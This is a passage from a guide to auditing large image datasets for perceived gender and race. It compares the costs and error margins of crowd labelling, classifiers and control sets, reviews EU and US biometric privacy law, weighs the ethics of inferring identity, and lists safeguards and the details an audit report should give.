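The next table compares crowd labels with the three cheaper methods. It assumes a million pictures in the single collection, ten million in the sub-collections, groups of equal size, and a free classifier that is right for 90 per cent of people. Computing costs are based on the earlier estimate for LAION-400M. The control set costs $63 because choosing its 50 items well takes about 500 labels.

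| Method | One collection | 1,000 sub-collections | Everyone in LAION-400M | Error in a group's share | Main assumption | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd labels | $134 | $48,000 | $25 million | ±3 points for one collection and ±5 for each sub-collection, plus any mistakes that workers share | Workers see people as the audit intends | Shares, or individuals if workers label everyone |
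| Classifier alone | $5 | $50 | $11,500 | Unknown; up to about 12 points in recent gender tests | The classifier's mistakes cancel out | Shares and individuals |
| Classifier with a labelled sample | $53 | $17,400 | $11,600 | ±3 points for one collection, ±5 for each sub-collection, ±2 for LAION-400M | The sample is random and its human labels are right | Corrected shares; individual labels keep their errors |
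| Reusable control set | $63 | $63 | Unsuitable | Up to 25 points for gender in one test | Each group looks the same in the control set and in the collections | Shares only |

For one collection, the best choice is a random sample with crowd labels. Adding a classifier cuts the number of labels from 1,068 to 385, but this saves only $81, which is probably less than the cost of a researcher's first few hours setting up the software. A control set makes little sense here, because using the same 500 labels on a sample of the collection itself would give the share to within 4.4 points without assuming anything about what women and men look like.

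For 1,000 sub-collections, using the classifier reduces the labels needed in each from 385 to 139 and saves about $30,000 in total. Correcting every share with error rates measured once, on a sample pooled from all the sub-collections, can make the shares less accurate. In the earlier example of hospitals and building sites, the classifier labelled 70 and 30 per cent of people as women when the true share was half in both places. Its average error rates are s = 0.8 and f = 0.2. Correcting both places with those rates gives 83 and 17 per cent, so the false gap grows from 40 percentage points to 67.

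A safer way to save money is to run the classifier on everything and then pay for human labels only where they are most useful. Labelling 385 pictures from each of the 50 sub-collections that look most unbalanced would cost about $2,400. Labelling another 50 sub-collections, chosen at random, would cost the same and show what the classifier tends to miss. If the classifier came within 10 points of the human labels in all 50 random sub-collections, the auditor could be fairly confident that it was as close in at least 94 per cent of the rest. A control set like that of Keswani and Celis could replace the classifier for screening, but it would need the same check.

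Only a classifier can label everyone in LAION-400M at a reasonable price. Adding 1,000 human labels costs $125 and corrects the estimate of each group's overall share, but the researcher still won't know which individuals the classifier got wrong. This matters when the researcher uses the labels to make a comparison, such as who appears beside captions about crime. The researcher then needs human labels for two random samples, one from the pictures with those captions and one from the rest. At 1,000 labels each, the samples would cost $250, which is small compared with the cost of the whole audit.

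### When cost doesn't decide

All four methods, as priced here, measure perceived attributes. An auditor who needs to know how people identify has to ask them or find an existing record of their answers.

The cost also depends on the attribute. Skin tone needs about twelve judgements per picture, which raises the price of labelling the single collection to $534. For a group that makes up 1.71 per cent of a collection, estimating its share to within ±0.5 percentage points takes 2,583 labels, which cost $323. A control set with an error of several points would be useless for a group this small.

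The material may also be unsuitable for crowd workers. A hospital can't post its patients' photographs on a public marketplace. Scraped collections can be unpleasant to view, and Girrbach and colleagues cite an earlier audit that found a significant amount of hateful content in LAION-400M's captions. Using a classifier spares workers most of this material, though somebody still has to label the sample.

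An open model run on the researcher's own computer makes an audit easier to repeat than a commercial service does. It also keeps the pictures in one place, which can matter legally.

### European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, generally prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data. An annotated version of the EU AI Act's *Article 4a* lists these categories, which include racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health, sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone. Gender and age are not on the list, so the GDPR's ordinary rules usually govern an audit of those.

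A race label falls under the EU's stricter rules for special-category data even if a model inferred it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the EU's highest court has held that processing falls under these rules when it can reveal special-category information. Skin tone is a harder case because a tone label only sometimes suggests ethnic origin.

Anyone who labels race therefore needs one of the GDPR's exceptions. They can seldom get explicit consent from strangers in scraped photographs. The exception for scientific research can help academics, but it depends on further EU or national law and requires safeguards.

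The EU's AI Act also allows companies to process special-category data to look for bias. This permission originally covered only providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the companies that develop them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that provision with a broader Article 4a, which also covers providers of other AI systems and models, and deployers, the organisations that use them. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

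The permission is narrow. The processing must be "strictly necessary to ensure bias detection and correction", and the article adds that, for this wider group, it "does not create any obligation" to look for bias. Several of its conditions affect the choice of method:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively.
- The special-category data are "not transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties".
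- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

If read literally, the ban on access by other parties seriously hinders the use of crowd annotation and commercial classifiers, at least for race. It is less clear whether the ban covers a contractor working under the company's instructions, so a company should get legal advice before it sends pictures out. The necessity test also favours small samples, because a company that can estimate the share it needs from 1,068 labels would have trouble justifying race labels for everyone.

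Article 4a names only providers and deployers, so a university researcher who audits somebody else's dataset may not be able to rely on it and would have to use the research exception. A separate proposal, also called the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR. As of 1 July 2026, it still had to go through the EU's legislative process, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

### The ban on biometric categorisation

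The AI Act also bans some systems that sort people by their faces or bodies. Article 5(1)(g) covers systems that "categorise individually natural persons based on their biometric data" to work out their race, their sexual orientation or sex life, their religion or philosophy, their politics, or whether they belong to a trade union. It doesn't mention gender or age. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, issued in February 2025, state that sorting people by skin colour differs from inferring their race and isn't banned.

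The article exempts "any labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets" from its prohibition, which would otherwise seem to cover a race classifier. The European Commission explains that developers may need such labels to make sure their data represent all demographic groups equally, which is a good description of a demographic audit.

The Commission's guidelines give "attribute estimation", which means counting people by age, gender or ethnicity, as an example of individual categorisation. The Future of Privacy Forum's analysis seems to suggest that the ban would not apply, because it treats attribute estimation as analysis of a group. The Commission's reading is more natural, since a classifier has to label each face before anyone can add up the labels. An auditor should therefore rely on the exception for labelling datasets rather than on the Forum's argument.

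That exception covers only "lawfully acquired" data, so it may not apply if somebody scraped the photographs in breach of the GDPR. An auditor who downloads a public dataset often has no way to check this. Another part of Article 5 bans untargeted scraping of faces to build facial recognition databases. The Commission says that this ban doesn't cover databases used to train or test models when nobody identifies the people shown.

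The ban covers only AI systems that use biometric data, so it doesn't apply to people who label race by hand or to programs that infer race from names and addresses. The Commission also excludes sorting people by clothes or accessories, although clothing is one of the least reliable clues a classifier can use. The GDPR still applies in all of these cases.

Classifiers not covered by the ban can still count as high-risk if they are intended to use biometric data to sort people by sensitive attributes. High-risk systems are subject to extra duties, but the Digital Omnibus postponed many of the deadlines for meeting them to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

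### Biometric privacy law in the United States

In the United States, the rules on biometric data come mainly from the states. The best-known, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, requires private companies to inform people in writing and obtain a written release before collecting a "scan of hand or face geometry", among other identifiers. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, so damages for even a modest number of Illinois residents in a collection could exceed the cost of the audit.

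The Act excludes photographs, but several courts have applied it to face scans that software makes from photographs. Whether the Act covers an attribute classifier probably depends on what the software computes. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the Act does not cover numerical "face signatures" that could not identify anyone. By this reasoning, a program that outputs only "woman" or "man" seems safer than one that also stores a numerical template that could be matched with a name. Hand labelling does not raise this question because it involves no face scan.

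### Whether to infer identity at all

A lawful audit can still harm people. Drawing on work by Keyes and colleagues, Andrus and Villeneuve argue that people lose some control over who they are when others infer their identity. A gender classifier also depends on the assumption that gender is fixed and visible, which trans and non-binary people have good reason to reject.

Hanna and colleagues object to treating race as an attribute of a person, like height, when it is a "structural, institutional, and relational phenomenon". Studies that compare groups using datasets that record race this way can encourage people to attribute differences to the groups themselves instead of to how others treat them.

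Labels made for one purpose can also be used later for another. Andrus and Villeneuve give the example of PATTERN, a tool that the US government built to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending and to guide rehabilitation programmes. In March 2020, officials told prisons to use it to decide whom to move to home confinement during the pandemic. Someone could just as easily repurpose a file that labels 200 million people by race.

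The usual reply is that nobody can correct a disparity without measuring it. Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues make this point in the title of their 2020 paper, *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, US health authorities asked for the race of everyone treated for symptoms, but many state and local agencies left it out. According to Andrus and Villeneuve, this hid how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino people were until the data and the methods of inference improved.

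The same example shows the limits of the reply, because the figures were useful only to people who could act on them. Andrus and Villeneuve warn that a company can use fairness measurements to make a system look acceptable when the real harm comes from using it at all. A balanced set of faces, for example, doesn't make a surveillance system harmless. They also point out that interviews and other small studies can reveal unequal treatment without labelling everybody.

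The reply is weakest for groups that the method has no category for. Girrbach and colleagues used only two genders, partly because fewer than 1 per cent of the perceived gender labels in FACET were "nonbinary". They acknowledge that this contributes to the erasure of non-binary people from datasets. Such an audit harms non-binary people by labelling them but doesn't measure how many are in the dataset.

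The objections are much stronger against some audits than others. An auditor who counts perceived race in a random sample and then deletes the labels creates little that anyone could misuse, and the result may expose a real imbalance. Labelling every person in a huge collection creates a lasting record of guesses about strangers, so it needs a stronger justification than curiosity about the total. One such justification is a question about captions or occupations that a sample can't answer.

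### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to publish totals and delete the individual labels. Totals can still reveal something about a person if a group is very small, or if someone can compare two versions of a table that differ by one person. Differential privacy guards against this by adding random noise to each count. At a common setting, the noise typically changes a count by one or two people, which is negligible in a count of 100,000 but could badly distort a count of six. Andrus and Villeneuve note that all such methods can introduce biases of their own.

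Researchers who need individual labels can restrict access to them, but this works only if they also restrict everything from which the labels can be reconstructed. Girrbach and colleagues provide their gender and race labels, and the classifiers, only on request and to people who accept terms prohibiting surveillance, predictive policing, biometric identification and commercial profiling. But they publicly release written descriptions of the people, some of which state that the person is a woman or is wearing traditional Middle Eastern clothes. Anyone could recover many of the restricted gender labels by searching these descriptions for simple words.

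Companies can also have a trusted third party keep the demographic labels, or use encrypted calculations that return only totals. Andrus and Villeneuve describe both, but prefer to add a data trust or cooperative, through which the people in the data help decide on its categories and uses. This works better for data about a company's customers than for a scraped dataset, because people in a scraped dataset don't know they are in it.

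Deleting labels makes an audit harder to check. A reasonable compromise is to publish each worker's answers under random item numbers, without the pictures or links to them. Other researchers could then recalculate the agreement between workers and compare workers from different countries, though they couldn't look at a disputed picture. For race labels under Article 4a, a company should first make sure that the published answers no longer count as personal data.

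### What to report

The table shows what a reader needs to judge a result. Its example is invented and extends the earlier case of a million photographs, in which a classifier put the share of women at 47 per cent and a correction raised it to 53.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Attribute | Perceived gender of the main person in each photograph |
| Categories | Woman, man, can't tell; the instructions to workers are in an appendix |
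| Collection and sample | 1,000 photographs drawn at random from 1,000,000, all downloaded in November 2026 |
| Missing and unclear cases | No photographs missing; 40 of the 1,000 people labelled "can't tell" |
| Error rates on this collection | The classifier labelled as women 450 of 530 women (85%), 12 of 430 men (3%) and 8 of 40 unclear people (20%) |
| Correction | Average difference between human and classifier labels: (80 − 20)/1,000, or 6 points |
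| Result and margin of error | 53% women, ±1.9 points |
| Labellers and pay | Three workers per photograph, from five countries, at $15 an hour; Fleiss' kappa 0.88 |

With these details, a reader can redo the calculation or calculate the share differently. Women are 53 per cent of all the people in the sample but 55 per cent of those with a clear gender. If all 40 people whose gender is unclear were women, women would be 57 per cent of the sample, so the unclear cases matter more than the margin of error.

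An audit report needs to give the classifier's error rate for every group it discusses. A claim about darker-skinned women, for example, requires the error rate for darker-skinned women and the number of people it was measured on. Rates from another dataset are a poor substitute, and an overall accuracy figure is worse. If the audit used only human labels, the report should instead give annotator agreement for each attribute.

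For race, the report should also show which categories the labellers confused. The two people who checked the LAION-400M labels often disagreed over who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and over who was East Asian or Southeast Asian. Readers will then put little weight on a small difference between the White and Latino shares. In the same check, the classifier chose "unclear" more often than the human labellers did, so a report should give the unclear rate for both.

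An audit should report missing pictures separately because scraped collections shrink. LAION publishes web addresses instead of images, and Girrbach and colleagues could retrieve only 90.7 per cent of the original pairs in September 2022. If the share of women in the lost pictures were 20 percentage points higher than in the rest, the share in the original collection would be about 1.9 points higher than in the part they audited. An auditor who downloads the collection today will probably find fewer pictures still, and should give the date and the number retrieved before comparing the result with theirs.
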